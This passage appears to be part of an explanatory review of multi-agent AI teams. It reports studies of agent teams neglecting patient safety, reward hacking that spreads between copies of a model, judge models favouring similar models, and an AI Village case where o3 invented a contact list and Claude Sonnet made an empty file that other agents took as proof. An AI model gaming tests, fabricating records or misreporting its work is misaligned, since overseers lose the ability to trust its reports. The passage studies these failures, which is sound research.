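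Some fixes do not depend on the model. In another task, agents edited a shared food order or booking, and one agent often completed the order or booking before reading the others' messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read the messages. With this block, 73.1 per cent of the failed Opus runs and 62.3 per cent of the failed Sonnet runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 and 30.3 per cent when they were rerun without it.

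### Eight programmers and no one in charge of safety

Agents that share a goal can also leave important work to each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The study did not test teams that mixed models.

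The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to reach 95 per cent. That cost at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

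Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can therefore misjudge how a team will behave if it tests only one copy of its model, or tests a team on only one task.

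Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. A language model labelled the behaviours from the agents' records. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced the labels even though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the behaviours explained less of the gap.

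The remedies allow only a rough comparison of uniform and mixed roles, because the team had a manager from the start and its members never had identical roles. In one version, the researchers told all eight programmers to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system. In another, the manager gave that job to one programmer, who could change any file. Making everyone responsible did not reliably close the sepsis gap. Naming a safety lead closed it for three of the five models, and combining the lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably.

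Peer review was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The reviewers may have shared the programmers' blind spots, since both ran on the same model, or they may have reviewed each part without checking the whole. Testing a different model as the reviewer would help separate these explanations.

A leader does not always improve a team's results. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested three leadership styles on question-answering teams, using three models and four kinds of question. Only two of the 36 combinations did better than a simple vote taken before any discussion. Kwak suggests that leadership helps only when the first vote is often wrong, the team can correct it, and ordinary discussion does not already do so. The members of each of these teams worked on the same question, whereas the sepsis team had divided its work into eight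 parts, possibly leaving no agent responsible for problems with the whole program.

### How a cheat spreads between copies

Agents in a team can pick up bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

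Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents free to cheat or not. An agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of the free agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated at a rate of 44 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

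All 12 networks used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid tested other models separately by showing them a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. One example raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Given these differences, mixing models might slow the spread of cheating. Suppose each cheating agent leads R others to cheat, on average, when all are susceptible. If a share f of the agents, scattered through the network, never copy, that number falls to R(1 − f). With an R of 1.5, cheating grows when every agent is susceptible but dies out when 40 per cent are resistant, because each cheating agent then leads only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others to cheat. Nobody has tested this in a mixed network. A designer who knew which model was resistant could also use it for every agent instead of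 mixing models.

It may be difficult to know in advance which model will be most resistant to copying cheats. Vaid cites a 2026 study of coding teams by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. If the most resistant model changes from one setting to another, using a mix of models gives some protection against choosing the wrong one.

Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that a model can check its own copies. Luna also served as a reviewer and approved only one of the 172 cheats by other Luna agents. But catching the cheats did not stop later agents from copying them. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated too, although the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected.

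### Judges that favour similar models

A cheat of this kind is visible in the code, and the rules forbid it. A mistake is harder to catch if the checker would have made it too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem with a measure of how similar two models' answers are. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

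κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. When the questions have n options each and the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ = (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

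The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because a good judge resembles other good models. But after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

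In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice versions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

This study compared similar and dissimilar pairs of judge and model, not uniform and mixed teams. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove similarity causes the bias, because they could not make a model less similar without also making it less capable. They also found that when a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

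Choosing a judge from another company may help less as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The finding agrees with the larger comparison of shared wrong answers by Kim, Garg and colleagues, described earlier.

### One model or several

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists easier maintenance and predictability as the benefits of using one model throughout an organisation. The drawback is correlated failure, where a single malicious prompt, for example, can make many agents fail in the same way. These failures are easy to miss because agents that agree look reliable.

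Dividing a fixed number of tests among several models makes a flaw in any given model more likely to be missed. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that shows up in one task in 1,000, and the company can run 3,000 test tasks. If it uses one model, the tests miss an existing flaw with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it divides the tests equally among three models, they miss an existing flaw in a given model with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

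| Chance of an undetected flaw | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| In any given agent | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| In every agent | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

An agent in the mixed team is about seven times as likely to have an undetected flaw, but the team is about a hundred times less likely to have one in every member. A company that can tolerate a few bad agents but not a complete failure should prefer the mixture, while one that a single bad agent could seriously harm might prefer the model it can test thoroughly. These figures assume the models' flaws are independent. Shared flaws would make the mixed team more likely to fail completely, as they do for software written in several versions.

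A company could use one model for the agents that do the work and another to check them. This keeps most of the work predictable while reducing the chance that worker and checker make the same mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends varying the models in a system, especially when one of them evaluates the others. But the checker also has to be capable. In the study by Goel and colleagues, more capable judges followed the true accuracy of the answers more closely, so replacing a strong judge with a weak one just because it is different could make the checking worse.

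Mixing models also does not ensure that anyone checks the facts. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together online. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with its name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Reid and colleagues suggest that recording who created each shared file, and on what evidence, would have helped expose the mistake. Such records would be just as useful in a team with only one model.
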